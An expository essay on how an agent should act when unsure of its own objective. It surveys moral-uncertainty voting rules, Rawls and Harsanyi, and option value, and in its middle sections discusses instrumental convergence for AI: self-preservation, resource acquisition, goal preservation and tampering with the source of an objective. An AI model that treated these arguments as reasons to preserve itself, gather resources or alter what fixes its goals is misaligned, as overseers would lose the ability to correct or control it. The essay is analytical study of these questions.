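The case for counting lower ranks comes from an example in which a judge, Julia, is confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She has 35 per cent credence in a theory that ranks convicting first, a retrial second and acquitting last. She has 34 per cent credence in a theory that ranks a retrial first and convicting last, and 31 per cent in one that ranks acquitting first and convicting last. Convicting is the option most likely to be right, by one percentage point, but the other two theories both rank it last. All three theories rank a retrial first or second, and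 the Borda count selects it.

MacAskill and colleagues also considered methods that always pick an action if it wins every head-to-head comparison. They rejected these methods because an agent using any of them can become more confident in a theory and, as a result, switch to an action that theory ranks lower, which cannot happen with the Borda count.

It assumes that every step down a ranking matters equally. If a late arrival were worth 1 instead of 70, refuelling would still come second under both sailing orders and win by 1.2 to 1.1. But refuelling's expected value on the original scale would be 20.8, against 50 for sailing north.

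Listing the same action twice can also change the result. In a variant of the trolley problem, a bystander can save five people from a runaway train by flicking a switch, which kills one person, or by pushing a large man onto the track. With one set of credences, the Borda count ranks flicking the switch first. If the switch can go left or right with the same effect, and the bystander lists these as two actions, the count ranks doing nothing first. MacAskill and colleagues give every action a size, with the sizes adding up to 1, so that the two ways of flicking the switch together have the same size as the single action they replace. They also use sizes to keep duplicates from affecting equal variance.

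Sizes deal with exact duplicates, but near-duplicates are harder. Say the captain notices a slower northern route, worth 90 if the order is to go north and nothing otherwise. A plain Borda count over the four actions favours the fast route over refuelling, by 1.85 to 1.7, because the fast route earns extra points for beating the slow one. The fast route still wins, by 0.15 to 0.13, if the two routes split the northern third of the total size equally and an action's score is the size of what it beats minus the size of what beats it. The captain would have to say how much of the space of options a slow route takes up, and that question seems to have no better answer than the original one about units.

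### Regret and dominance

An agent's regret is how much better it could have done under the true objective. The minimax regret rule is to pick the action whose largest possible regret is smallest:

R(a) = maxᵢ [ max_b Uᵢ(b) − Uᵢ(a) ]

Here b ranges over all the available actions. Sailing north or south has a regret of 100 if the order was to sail the other way or to guard the harbour. Refuelling has a regret of 30 if the order was to sail in either direction, and none if it was to guard the harbour. The captain refuels because its worst regret, 30, is the smallest.

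The rule doesn't use credences, so an agent that has none can apply it, but a captain who is 99 per cent sure of the northern order will still stay in port. The choice also still depends on the units. If the northern payoffs are multiplied by 10, refuelling has a worst regret of 300 and sailing north still has one of 100, so the ship goes north. The list of actions again matters too. Suppose the original payoffs apply and the captain can also take a reckless passage through the ice, worth 180 if the order is to go north and −200 otherwise. Its worst regret is 300, so the captain won't take it. But it raises the best available result under the northern order, which increases refuelling's worst regret to 110. The captain now sails north, because the worst regret of doing so is still 100.

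Dominance requires the least information. One action dominates another if it is at least as good under every candidate and better under at least one, so the captain can identify dominated actions without credences or a common scale. It is hard to think of a reason to keep a dominated action. Dropping such actions first would remove the treasonous deal and the slower northern route, and equal variance and the Borda count would then both return to selecting refuelling.

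This protection is easily lost, though. If the slow route keeps the harbour in sight for an extra day, worth 1 under the harbour order, it is no longer dominated, and the Borda count again favours going north, by 1.75 to 1.7. Dominance also can't settle the captain's choice among the three original actions, since each is best under one of the orders. The more varied the candidate objectives, the less often one action will be at least as good as another under all of them.

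### A parliament of candidates

An agent could imagine delegates for the candidate objectives bargaining in a parliament, instead of choosing an exchange rate between the objectives. Nick Bostrom suggested this in 2006, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets it out in detail. Each objective gets delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises. Then they vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides.

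Under simple plurality, the delegates for one candidate objective could ignore the rest if they held more than half the seats. Newberry and Ord therefore prefer that the delegates expect a lottery, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain. The agent actually takes the option with the most votes, to avoid occasionally drawing one that almost nobody supports. Real politicians would soon notice this deception, but it can last here because the delegates are imaginary.

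The captain's parliament has 50 northern delegates, 30 southern and 20 for the harbour. If they don't reach a deal, each group votes for its favourite. Each on their own scale, the northern delegates then expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 64, the southern delegates expect 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 44, and the harbour delegates expect 20. An agreement to refuel gives them 70, 70 and 100, so every group gains. If the northern payoffs are multiplied by 10, the northern delegates still gain, with 700 instead of 640, so the groups can reach this agreement without comparing northern units with southern ones.

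However, the agreement has to be binding, because if everyone else votes to refuel, the northern delegates can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 = 85 by breaking their word. Without a theory of how the bargaining ends, the model doesn't determine a choice.

Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament is better than averaging at finding compromises. Suppose two candidate objectives are equally likely, and each of two options is worth 100 under one objective and 0 under the other. A third option is worth 60 under both. Averaging picks the third option only if the exchange rate gives neither objective more than 1.5 times the weight of the other. The delegates would accept it at any exchange rate, because each side can expect only 50 from the lottery between the first two options.

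Another suggested advantage of a parliament is that it could choose compromises that no average would, such as an option worth 45 to each side. This is less convincing, because delegates who maximize expected value would prefer the lottery, which has an expected value of 50 to each side.

A more serious problem is that the parliament's choices can form a cycle. Suppose three equally likely candidates rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. An agent that votes on each decision separately can make a series of choices that every candidate ranks below some other available series. Bundling decisions into one vote lets delegates give way on those that matter little to them in order to get their way on those that matter more. Avoiding the problem completely would take a single vote on everything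 the agent will ever do, which Newberry and Ord admit would be too complex to give practical guidance. They recommend using common sense to decide how much to bundle.

### When one candidate swamps the rest

Even when the objectives share a common scale, averaging over them can lead to strange choices. Suppose the captain gives a credence of 0.001 to a rumour that the real order is to sink the ship in the harbour mouth and block an invasion. Sinking it is worth 100,000 if the rumour is true and nothing otherwise, and the other actions are worth nothing if it is true. Sinking the ship then has an expected value of 100, while refuelling has an expected value of 0.999 × 76, or about 75.9. A captain who averages should therefore sink the ship, despite being 99.9 per cent sure that this is a mistake.

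Philosophers call this swamping. Brian Hedden's example, which MacAskill and colleagues quote, compares a theory that values total happiness with one that values average happiness. A policy would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, maximizing expected value across the two theories favors the policy for anyone less than 99.9999999916 per cent confident in the average view. If an action has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, its expected value is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same difficulty, for instance when someone has a small credence in an infinitely good heaven, and that a solution to one problem will probably solve the other.

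Equal variance would cut the invasion order's contribution to about 0.002, on a scale where the leading actions score between 1 and 2. The Borda count and the parliament also limit an unlikely candidate's influence, but they do so by discarding or restricting information about stakes, which people often want to count. As Makins points out, drivers wear seat belts although they don't expect to crash. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead which suggests that any rule for choosing under uncertainty must be reckless about tiny chances of enormous value, excessively timid, or intransitive, like the voting circle.

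Makins proposes changing what goes into the average. Instead of asking how much value a theory assigns to an option, the agent asks how much it would want the option if the theory were true:

ED(a) = Σⱼ P(Tⱼ) × d(a | Tⱼ)

Here d(a | Tⱼ) is how much the agent desires action a, supposing theory Tⱼ is true. In Makins's example, a lottery winner has 0.4 credence in an impartial theory on which giving to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving to family is worth 10. The winner has 0.6 credence in another theory, on which they are worth 40 and 60. The ordinary average is 424 for the charity and 40 for the family. But even supposing the impartial theory is true, the winner may not care about it as much as those values would require. Suppose the winner's desire to give to the charity is 80 if the impartial theory is true and 40 if the other is, while the desire to give to family is 40 and 75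 respectively. Weighting these desires by credence gives 56 for the charity and 61 for the family.

All the desires belong to one person, so they are already on one scale. The method also covers moral codes like the Ten Commandments, which don't assign values. The philosopher Richard Bradley has denied that desires under different suppositions can be compared. Makins replies that people make such comparisons whenever they find a trip to the beach attractive if it is sunny and unattractive if it rains.

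Makins accepts that swamping can return if an agent's desires are extreme enough, but thinks it is less objectionable then. The repair depends on the agent wanting something besides following the right theory. Alice does, since she would like her dinner. A captain who wants only to carry out the orders, whatever they are, has no other desire to compare them against. Asking how much this captain would want an action if the order were to go north is the same as asking how much the northern order is worth.

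Jennifer Rose Carr, in *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), tries to avoid comparisons between theories by leaving theories out. The agent still maximizes expected value, but it divides its credence among smaller normative hypotheses that don't amount to theories. Alice, for instance, might consider how many times more valuable the bed nets are than the meal without asking whether utilitarianism is true. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, replies that an agent has to justify comparing values across any hypotheses it is unsure between, whether or not they are theories, and that smaller hypotheses don't supply the justification. Aboodi nevertheless argues that agents can put Carr's method into practice. Alice can use credences about how the two options compare without settling which theory is true, but she still needs good grounds for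 those credences, and leaving theories out doesn't provide them.

### Keeping the uncertainty in the ordering

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) questions whether an agent making high-stakes decisions should have a single complete ranking of outcomes. The argument starts from proofs in population ethics that several plausible principles can't all be true. A simplified example has three possible worlds. The first has a small, very happy population. In the second, those people are even happier, and a great many others exist whose lives are barely worth living. The third has as many people as the second, all equally well off, but only slightly better off than the worst-off people in the second. Many people judge the second world at least as good as the first, the third better than the second, and the first better than the third. No complete and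 consistent ranking can respect all three judgements.

One response is a partial order, which allows two outcomes to be incomparable. Eckersley proves that leaving one pair unranked is never enough to escape such a cycle, so at least two of the judgements have to become uncertain. If the agent firmly accepts the first two judgements, consistency commits it to ranking the third world above the first, and it can't be undecided about that pair alone.

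The other response is to assign probabilities to complete rankings, so that the agent might be 70 per cent sure that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking contradicts at least one of the three judgements. The probabilities that each judgement is contradicted therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/3 or more. For a cycle of n judgements, at least one must be 1/n or more.

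The captain's three orders don't agree on how to rank any two actions, so a partial order built only from their agreements is empty, just as the dominance test found no dominated action. Probabilities over rankings give a little more information. Refuelling is better than sailing south with probability 0.7, but better than sailing north with probability 0.5. These probabilities don't measure the size of a gain, so they can't show that refuelling risks 30 points while sailing north risks 100.

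One decision rule Eckersley suggests for such agents is to take the action most likely to be best if its lead over the next most likely is large enough, and otherwise to ask a supervisor. Sailing north has a 0.5 probability of being best and sailing south has 0.3, so the captain sails north if the required lead is 0.1 and asks for instructions if it is 0.25. Refuelling is the least likely to be best, so a captain following this rule never chooses it. An agent facing incomparable options could also choose at random, look for a clearly better option, do research to break the tie, or do nothing. Eckersley doesn't consider any of these ideal.

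## Acting on what almost every objective needs

A captain who cannot list the possible orders, or cannot compare them, may still see that the ship will need drinking water wherever it goes. The argument starts from a class of objectives that must include the agent's own, such as all the orders an admiralty might give a ship. If some means helps with every objective in the class, or with most of them, it is worth having before the agent knows which objective is its own.

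The strength of this argument depends on whether the means helps every objective, most objectives, or objectives on average. Suppose the captain can make any of three changes at the quay without losing time. Each entry below shows how much utility a change adds or removes under a given order.

| Change | Go north (0.5) | Go south (0.3) | Guard the harbour (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load fresh water | +5 | +5 | +1 | +4.2 |
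| Replace the guns with extra sails | +10 | +10 | −60 | −4 |
| Load extra guns | −5 | −5 | +40 | +4 |

Water helps under every order, so loading it is always better than leaving it behind. The extra sails will help with probability 0.8, but they are a bad choice on average because a ship without guns can't hold a harbour. The captain can know that something helps with most objectives without knowing how badly it damages the others. The extra guns will probably just slow the ship down, but they are worth loading on average. Reaching that conclusion requires everything that branching requires, including the common scale.

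A claim about "most" objectives requires a measure over objectives, which is not easy to choose. In a LessWrong discussion, *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, a commenter compares claims about most goals with the claim that half of all integers are even, whose truth depends on the order in which the integers are listed. In the list 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, ..., every whole number appears eventually, but only a third of the entries are even. The commenter proposes listing goals in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. Another participant objects that people don't have simple goals, so a result about simple goals may not apply to them.

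Whether a means helps "every" objective also depends on which class of objectives we consider. No means helps every logically possible objective, because one can always define an objective that consists of doing without it. The captain can disregard the possibility of an order never to carry water only because admiralties don't issue such orders. The captain therefore already knows something about the objective, even though this knowledge doesn't favour any particular order.

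### Rawls and Harsanyi

The best-known argument of this kind comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their class, ethnicity or talents. They also don't know their conception of the good, meaning their view of what makes a life worth living, so they can't choose principles to suit a life of prayer or a life of painting.

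Rawls has them reason from primary goods instead. These are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Rawls first described them as things that every rational person wants, whatever else they want. The parties judge a society by how it distributes these goods, and especially by what the worst off receive. Rawls argues that the parties would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, and would allow economic inequalities only if these benefit the worst off and are attached to positions open to all.

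Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s, in an argument separate from the theorem about weighted sums. His chooser imagines having an equal chance of being each member of society, and of having that person's preferences as well as that person's income and health. The chooser then picks the society s with the highest average utility:

W(s) = (1/n) × Σᵢ Uᵢ(s)

Here n is the number of people and Uᵢ is person i's utility function. This is branching, where each person's preferences are a candidate objective with credence 1/n.

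Rawls's parties and Harsanyi's chooser use different information. Suppose three people each have an income of 20 in society A, while in society B their incomes are 15, 40 and 50, and everything else is the same. Rawls's parties compare the lowest incomes, 20 and 15, and choose A. Harsanyi's chooser has to consider what the money is worth to each person. If moving from A to B lowers the poorest person's utility by 30 and raises the others' by 20 and 25, the average change is (−30 + 20 + 25)/3 = +5, so the chooser prefers B. If the richest person is instead a hermit with no use for an income above 20, the average change is (−30 + 20 + 0)/3, or about −3.3, so the chooser prefers A. Rawls's parties choose A in both cases because they don't consider the hermit's preferences.

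Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about whether to compare societies by primary goods or by preferences, and they disagree about risk. Rawls thought the parties have no basis for assigning probabilities to positions and should protect themselves against the worst one. Harsanyi thought this was far too cautious. Somebody could side with Rawls on primary goods and with Harsanyi on risk, and so average the primary goods, in which case B wins with a mean income of 35.

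In 1987, Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey asked groups of American undergraduates in a simulated original position how income should be distributed. The groups agreed on maximizing average income subject to a guaranteed minimum. Fewer than 5 per cent of participants preferred to maximize only the minimum income. The result counts against Rawls's prediction about risk, but it doesn't test his use of primary goods, because the students were dividing money and knew they wanted it.

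Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods are not equally useful for all conceptions of the good. They suit people with individual plans who mainly need resources and freedom from interference, but do much less for someone who thinks a good life requires a certain kind of community with shared aims. Adina Schwartz argued in the same year that some people would be better off with less, such as a socialist who believes wealth beyond a modest level gets in the way of a good life.

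Rawls had already pointed out that nobody has to accept a larger share than they want. That is a fair answer for the hermit, who can give the money away, but a weaker one for Schwartz's socialist, who can turn down a pay rise and still has to live among people who are all trying to get richer. A means that an agent can leave unused is harmless only if acquiring it doesn't also change the agent's surroundings.

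In later work, including the revised edition of the book, Rawls described primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens. He assumed that such citizens have an interest in being able to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, in addition to whatever conception they have now. This makes the argument easier to defend by narrowing the class of objectives it covers. It also changes the argument's basis from a general claim about what people want to a moral ideal of the citizen, which a monk under a lifelong vow might not share. But the revised version is a fairly good fit for an agent that doesn't know its objective, since such an agent has an interest in being able to find out and change course.

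Harsanyi's method favours no conception of the good in advance, but it requires comparing one person's gains with another's. Doubling the poorest person's utilities makes the average change (−60 + 20 + 25)/3 = −5, and the chooser switches from B to A. Harsanyi believed that people are similar enough to make these comparisons by imagining themselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes. Rawls has a smaller version of this problem, because the parties need some way to weigh liberties against income. He reduces it by giving the basic liberties priority and comparing only the worst-off positions, so the parties need to know much less than Harsanyi's chooser.

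### Convergent means, seen from inside

In AI research, the same form of argument was first used to predict how machines would behave. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to improve itself, protect itself, preserve its utility function and acquire resources, unless its designers counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He argues that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same means, even if their final goals are very different. He lists five such means: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

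This thesis is about agents whose goals are unknown to an observer, and it doesn't follow that an agent should act on it when its goals are unknown to itself. A clothes merchant watching ships prepare to leave can safely predict that every captain will buy suitable clothing, because those going north will buy furs and those going south will buy linen. A captain with sealed orders can't use this prediction to choose, because the shop sells only furs and linen, and neither is useful for both voyages. Money is useful to this captain because it can buy either one later. An agent that doesn't know its objective therefore needs means that are themselves convergent, while the observer's prediction can be right even if the means differ and only their general description is convergent.

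Self-preservation easily passes this test. Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists. An agent that hasn't learned its objective must also survive long enough to learn it. Even a captain who suspects that the order is to sink the ship should normally keep it afloat until the envelope is open. But self-preservation matters only to the extent that the agent is needed. If a second ship carries the same orders, losing the first matters less. Bostrom similarly notes that when software can copy itself, the survival of one particular copy may be unimportant.

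Better thinking and more information also seem likely to help, though Bostrom lists several limits. An agent with a reliable expert at hand may not need to know much itself. Learning takes time and storage, and some goals involve not knowing certain facts. Agents also have no general reason to remove every inconsistency from their beliefs. A bookmaker could exploit the inconsistencies, but an agent that never bets may lose little by keeping them. Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that stops needing intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. It can do without that part because its remaining tasks are simple. An agent that might still discover a demanding objective shouldn't be so quick to give up abilities it doesn't need today.

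The value of a technology depends on the objective more than it may seem. Mechanized looms made cloth more efficiently, but handloom weavers who foresaw the loss of their livelihood had good reasons to oppose them. Bostrom concludes that we can judge whether a technology is an improvement only relative to someone's final values and in a particular social setting. An agent that doesn't know its own values can still favour general tools, such as faster computation, over specialized ones, but it can't assume that every technical advance will help it.

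Resources raise the same difficulty. Bostrom argues that an agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, and would have some use for more of both even if its goals were modest. A machine whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips could spend extra resources on recounting them, if it had no better use for those resources. He also describes cases where the argument fails, such as when the agent lacks the technology to use what it acquires, or when competitors have already taken what is available.

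For an agent that doesn't know its own objective, the more important limit is that acquiring resources uses something up. Suppose the captain fells an island's trees for spare masts. The timber is a convergent means, since it would be useful on a voyage in any direction, but the order might be to protect the island. Felling the trees can't be undone and would violate that order, whereas keeping money in the ship's safe carries no such risk.

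### Preserving the objective, or whatever fixes it

The remaining item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's final goals unchanged, needs the most revision. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. But the captain's present goal of going north is only a best guess. A captain who protected that guess would throw the envelope overboard, because reading its contents might change the guess. This captain instead has reason to protect the envelope, the ability to read it and the intention to obey it. Bostrom allows for this in humans, suggesting that people may let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are and want their beliefs about them to improve.

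Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent might change its own final goals. It might adopt a goal of keeping promises so that others will trust it, or change its goals because it already wants to become more compassionate. It might also delete part of a complicated utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. An agent uncertain of its objective can delete such a part more safely if it keeps the source of the objective. A captain can forget the details of an unlikely order, because they will still be in the envelope if they turn out to matter.

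In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagines two AIs that initially make the same choices. One has the goal "maximize joy" with no justification, and the other derives its goals from a chain of reasoning. Both then discover that explicit goals are an inefficient way to organize their decisions, and redesign themselves. The first AI may decide that its goal was a by-product of the old design and drop it, while the second can work its goals out again from the reasons. Nobody built either system, so this is only an argument, though a plausible one. Goals derived from reasons will also change if the reasons do, which is a risk if the original goals were right but desirable if they were a guess.

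An agent's objective may also be implicit in how it works, without being written down anywhere. Omohundro expected such an agent to make its goals explicit, because later changes to a complex program would be unlikely to preserve goals that existed only in its structure. *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* asks why a program that merely behaves as if it had goals would bother to do this. One commenter replies that an agent steers the future, including its own future design, so it will tend to produce successors that steer the same way. Another points out that it could do so without stating its goals, just as someone can construct a composite number without specifying its factors. If so, the agent doesn't need to write its goals down, and doing so is dangerous if it then discards the original structure, because anything missing from the written version will be lost.

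### The timing problem

In 2025 the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler questioned whether even an agent that knows its goal has to preserve it. They understand instrumental rationality as taking the means to the goals one has. Suppose that Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Nobody offered her cake on Monday while she still had the goal, so she never failed to achieve a goal she had at the time. In their view, she was therefore never instrumentally irrational. They call this the timing problem. They agree that keeping a goal usually makes it easier to achieve, and deny only that rationality requires keeping it.

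One critic responds with the case of Marian, who wants a wall to be blue. Painting it takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it now won't be. The critic argues that refusing a necessary means to an end she currently has is enough to make her instrumentally irrational, no matter when the failure comes. Southan, Ward and Semler had anticipated an objection like this. They hold that a goal is a special kind of means, because giving it up never makes an agent fail at something it is still trying to do.

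Other critics think the argument depends on how the agent evaluates the future. An agent could maximize either of these:

E[ Σₜ U₀(sₜ) ]  or  E[ Σₜ Uₜ(sₜ) ]

Here E is the expected value, sₜ is the state of the world at time t, U₀ is the utility function the agent has now, and Uₜ is the one it will have at time t. An agent using the left-hand formula judges every future state by its present goal, so it will normally protect that goal. An agent using the right-hand formula would do best to give itself a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Southan replies that their argument doesn't assume that abandoning a goal satisfies anything, only that it leaves no goal unsatisfied.

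The critics seem right about Marian. She wants a blue wall, and if it stays unpainted she doesn't get one, even if she has stopped caring about it by then. The timing argument works better for someone whose only aim is never to fail at whatever they are trying to do at the time, which is an unusual aim.

The dispute matters for an agent that wants to fulfil whatever objective fits a description, because the description can have either form. Suppose a captain wants to carry out whatever order is in the envelope when it is opened. The captain can replace the order with a sheet that says "stay in port and rest", and fully succeed by obeying it. The swap would not help if the captain wanted to carry out what the admiralty wrote before sealing the envelope. The agent therefore has a reason to protect the source of its objective only if the description refers to that source as it was before the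 agent could tamper with it.

### Could an agent with no objective reason its way to one?

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky went further and argued that an AI could start without any goals and arrive at some by logic alone. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: FAQ Additions*, a message to a mailing list, set out the steps. Let P be the proposition that at least one goal has a value other than zero, and let q be its unknown probability. If P is false, every goal is worth nothing, so all actions are equally good. When the AI compares two actions, a and b, it gets

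EV(a) − EV(b) = q × [V(a | P) − V(b | P)] + (1 − q) × 0

where EV is expected value and V(a | P) is the value of a if P is true. The second term vanishes. The size of q affects how large the difference is, but not which action comes out ahead, so the AI can act as if P were true without believing it. It now has a goal G that is worth something, although it doesn't know what G is. If it also knows that thinking about a goal generally helps to achieve it, it can conclude that it should think about G.

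In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky recalls using the argument in 1997 to conclude that the right thing to do was to build a superintelligence that could work out the meaning of life. He reasoned that people had failed to agree on it, so the problem was probably too hard for them.

The cancelling step is correct, and it is useful to an ordinary uncertain agent. Say the captain gives a credence of 0.4 to the order being "do as you please", and reduces the other three credences in proportion. If the captain really has no preference in that case, and every action is worth 0, the totals for sailing north, sailing south and refuelling fall from 50, 30 and 76 to 30, 18 and 45.6. Refuelling still has the highest total, and would at any credence in that order below 1. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* adds that the possibility would also cancel if every action were worth some other equal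 amount, such as 100.

In a reply on the same list, Bostrom (1999) pointed out that an agent that knows absolutely nothing about objective values can't rule out that searching for them is the worst thing it could do. The captain can dismiss the possibility that opening the envelope is a terrible crime, because admiralties write orders for captains to read, but the blank-slate AI has no such background knowledge about G. Yudkowsky had accepted that the AI would need some knowledge to make choices, and expected general rules about goals to be enough. But the rule that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it comes from experience with goals that don't forbid thinking, and the AI would have to assume that G is one of them.

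Yudkowsky's own doubts began with the zero in the formula. *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how, in 2000, he realized that people might want an AI not to kill them even if life had no objective meaning. Brian Atkins, who was funding his work, would presumably prefer to stay alive in either case. If such preferences count, the actions are not equally good when P is false, so that possibility affects the choice. Suppose that building the machine is worth +10 if P is true and −1,000 if P is false, because it kills people who wanted to live. With q at 0.5, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495. Under the original argument, which gives those people's preferences no value, it is +5.

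A more basic objection is that an agent with no objective has no reason to act on the conclusion, even if every step of the argument is valid. Bostrom argued that rational action serves an agent's present preferences, so someone who has no wish to discover objective values and would rather play computer games is not irrational to play them. Yudkowsky answered at the time that an AI's choices follow from its reasoning, so goals are an unnecessary extra component. In March 1999 he also said that the argument did not depend on objective morality, because the AI only has to assume that one of its options is "most correct".

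The argument depends entirely on that assumption, though. Believing that an option is the most correct one is different from being disposed to choose it. A program can print the sentence "it is meaningful to create art" and never create any. If designers build an AI so that it always takes the option it judges most correct, they have given it the objective of doing whatever is worth doing, even though it doesn't yet know what that is. Such an AI is like the captain with sealed orders. An AI without that disposition would have no reason to find out what is worth doing or to do it.

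Yudkowsky gave up the view in stages. In September 2000 he still held that an AI could run without initial goals, but accepted that designers could give it default goals in case life turned out to have no meaning. By 2008 he had rejected the argument completely. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* traces the error to treating "should" as a force that would bind any mind that derived it. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he argues that whether an argument compels a mind depends on how that mind is built, since for any argument one could build a mind that rejects it. *Could Anything Be Right?* argues that people who discard every standard they inherited from evolution, hoping to find the true one, would have no way left to recognize it.

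## When more options help, and what has been proved

A captain with sealed orders is better off carrying money than furs, because money can still buy furs or linen after he opens the orders. Economists have studied this reason for keeping choices open since the 1970s, mostly in people who don't yet know what they will want. AI researchers and philosophers have since proved theorems about agents with random goals. The exact versions of the claim depend on when the agent learns its objective, which the informal version leaves vague.

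### Choosing a menu before knowing your tastes

David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. For example, a diner might book a restaurant a week ahead with a credence of 0.6 that she will want steak and 0.4 that she will want fish. If she wants steak, steak will be worth 10 to her and fish 4. If she wants fish, fish will be worth 10 and steak 2. A restaurant that serves only steak is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 to her, and one that serves only fish is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because she can decide on the night. If she were certain of her tastes, a menu would be worth exactly as much as its best item, so adding a dish she likes less would not increase its value.

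In general, the value of a menu is the average, over possible tastes, of its best item:

V(M) = Σₛ pₛ × max_{x in M} Uₛ(x)

Here M is the menu, s is a possible taste, pₛ is the credence in s, and Uₛ(x) is how good item x would be under s. A refuelled ship gives the captain a menu of three items, which is worth 76 by the formula, as before. If a storm closes the southern route, the menu is worth 0.5 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 55, so the option of going south was worth 21.

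Kreps derived the formula by starting with somebody who can rank all the menus made from a finite set of items and adding two conditions. First, a menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains. Second, if adding certain items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu that contains the original brings none either. Kreps proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if they had a list of possible future tastes and added up the value of the best item under each.

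Many different lists of tastes can produce the same ranking, so an outsider can't work out which list the diner has. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved this by allowing menus of lotteries, such as a 70 per cent chance of steak and a 30 per cent chance of fish. They also required the diner to treat mixtures of menus much as expected utility theory treats mixtures of outcomes. The list of tastes is then essentially unique.

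With three dishes, each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the dishes, and each taste is a direction across the triangle in which lotteries get better. If a menu contains every lottery on or inside a circle, the single best lottery for each taste is the point on the circle furthest in that direction. The diner thinks the menu is worse without a thin sliver of its edge exactly when her list includes a taste whose best lottery was in the sliver. Repeating this test all round the circle recovers her list.

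But the test can't recover her credences, because her choices reveal only the product of credence and stakes. This is the same difficulty about units as before. Someone could learn all of an agent's candidate objectives from its choices among menus and still not know which of them the agent considers likely.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini also proved a version that does not assume larger menus are never worse. Some tastes then lower a menu's value, as they might for a dieter who prefers a restaurant without desserts.

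### One outcome or three

Suppose an agent must choose between two paths, one leading to a single outcome and the other to a choice of three others. The agent has no idea how good any of the outcomes is, so it treats the utility of each as an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

If the agent will never learn its utilities, both paths are worth 1/2, so the two extra outcomes on the second path don't help. The agent has to pick one of the three outcomes there blindly, and each has an average utility of 1/2.

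If the agent will learn its utilities before the final choice, the first path is still worth 1/2, because there is nothing to choose. On the second it can take the best of three. The chance that all three utilities are below x is x × x × x, so the best of them has density 3x², and its average is

∫₀¹ x × 3x² dx = 3/4

The gain of 1/4 comes entirely from being able to match the choice to the objective. If the agent has only a probability q of learning in time, the second path is worth

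(1 − q) × 1/2 + q × 3/4 = 1/2 + q/4

An agent with an even chance of learning in time should therefore give up at most 1/8 to keep three options instead of one.

With n options instead of three, the best one averages n/(n + 1). The advantage over a single outcome is q/6 for two options, q/4 for three and 2q/5 for nine, and it never reaches q/2. The first few extra options add much more than later ones.

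These figures assume that the options differ. Three berths in the same harbour count as three outcomes, but any order that makes one of them good makes them all good. If the three outcomes share a single utility with probability r and are otherwise independent, the second path is worth 1/2 + q(1 − r)/4. The figures also assume that the agent can reliably bring about the outcome it chooses. Suppose each choice brings about its own outcome only half the time and otherwise leads to a fourth outcome that the agent can't influence. The path is then worth 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8, even with q = 1.

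### When every objective has an equally likely opposite

An agent might think that each candidate objective is exactly as likely as its opposite. On a scale from 0 to 1, the opposite of U is 1 − U, which rates the best outcome worst and the worst best. The average of the two is

1/2 × U(x) + 1/2 × (1 − U(x)) = 1/2

for every outcome x. If this agent never learns which objective is its own, it has no reason to prefer anything to anything else.

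If it learns in time, it gets the best item under U half the time and the worst item under U, which the opposite objective rates highest, the other half. The menu is then worth

1/2 + 1/2 × (highest U − lowest U)

A menu of three outcomes with utilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 under U is worth 0.85. The middle outcome adds nothing, because it is not the best option under either objective. The menu's value depends on how far apart its best and worst options are. With independent uniform utilities, the best and worst of three average 3/4 and 1/4, so the formula gives 3/4 again.

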